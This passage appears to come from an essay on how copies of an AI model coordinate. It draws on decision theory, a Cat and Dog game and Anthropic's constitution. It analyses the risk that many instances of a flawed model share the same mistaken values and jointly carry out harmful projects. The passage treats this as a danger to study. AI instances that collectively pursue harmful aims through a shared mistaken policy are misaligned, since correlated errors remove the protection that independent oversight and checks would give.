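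A model may also fail to connect its own name with itself. In the first study, Sonnet 4 was told that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4", and in one explanation it treated this as a sign that its opponent was another AI. The experiments show that a statement about identity can change how much models share, but not that models reason about their copies as updateless or evidential decision theory recommends. Long and Teplica acknowledge that they do not know what causes the change.

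### When every instance makes the same mistake

Developers already deploy many instances of a model together. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes one instance acting as an orchestrator that directs others. The orchestrator has the role of a customer giving instructions, and it treats what the other instances send back as information rather than commands. Two instances may also negotiate with each other on behalf of different people, so they can have different aims despite having the same weights.

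Anthropic wants Claude to treat other AI systems much as it would treat people in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences. Claude can be suspicious of agents that show ill intent. Its trust is meant to depend on an agent's role and conduct, as Regan would recommend, since even an identical partner may have different instructions or have malfunctioned.

Anthropic also generally prefers developing good judgment in its models to giving them strict rules. It grants that rules make behaviour more predictable, but argues that judgment works better in unanticipated situations. Coordination needs both rules and judgment. A fixed rule for using the light would earn 10 in Cat and Dog, but a fixed rule to push would leave Whiff pushing alone if Poof didn't push.

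Matching behaviour is valuable only when the shared policy is good. Anthropic warns that, because training is imperfect, a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Other instances of that version would then be likely to have them too. Suppose Whiff and Poof are two such instances, and both believe that pushing together is worth 10 when it is really worth −10. If they coordinate perfectly, they both push and produce −10. If each tossed a coin instead, the expected value would be −1, because they would push together only a quarter of the time.

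The danger increases when harm requires many participants. Suppose a project will do harm if at least sixty of a hundred agents join it, and each agent has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least sixty join is negligible. If they are instances of one model and all make the same mistake, the chance is 5%. Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the others provide no protection against its errors.

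Under Regan's theory, the mistaken Whiff and Poof would not be cooperators, but copies of a model can follow a shared policy without understanding what results it will have.
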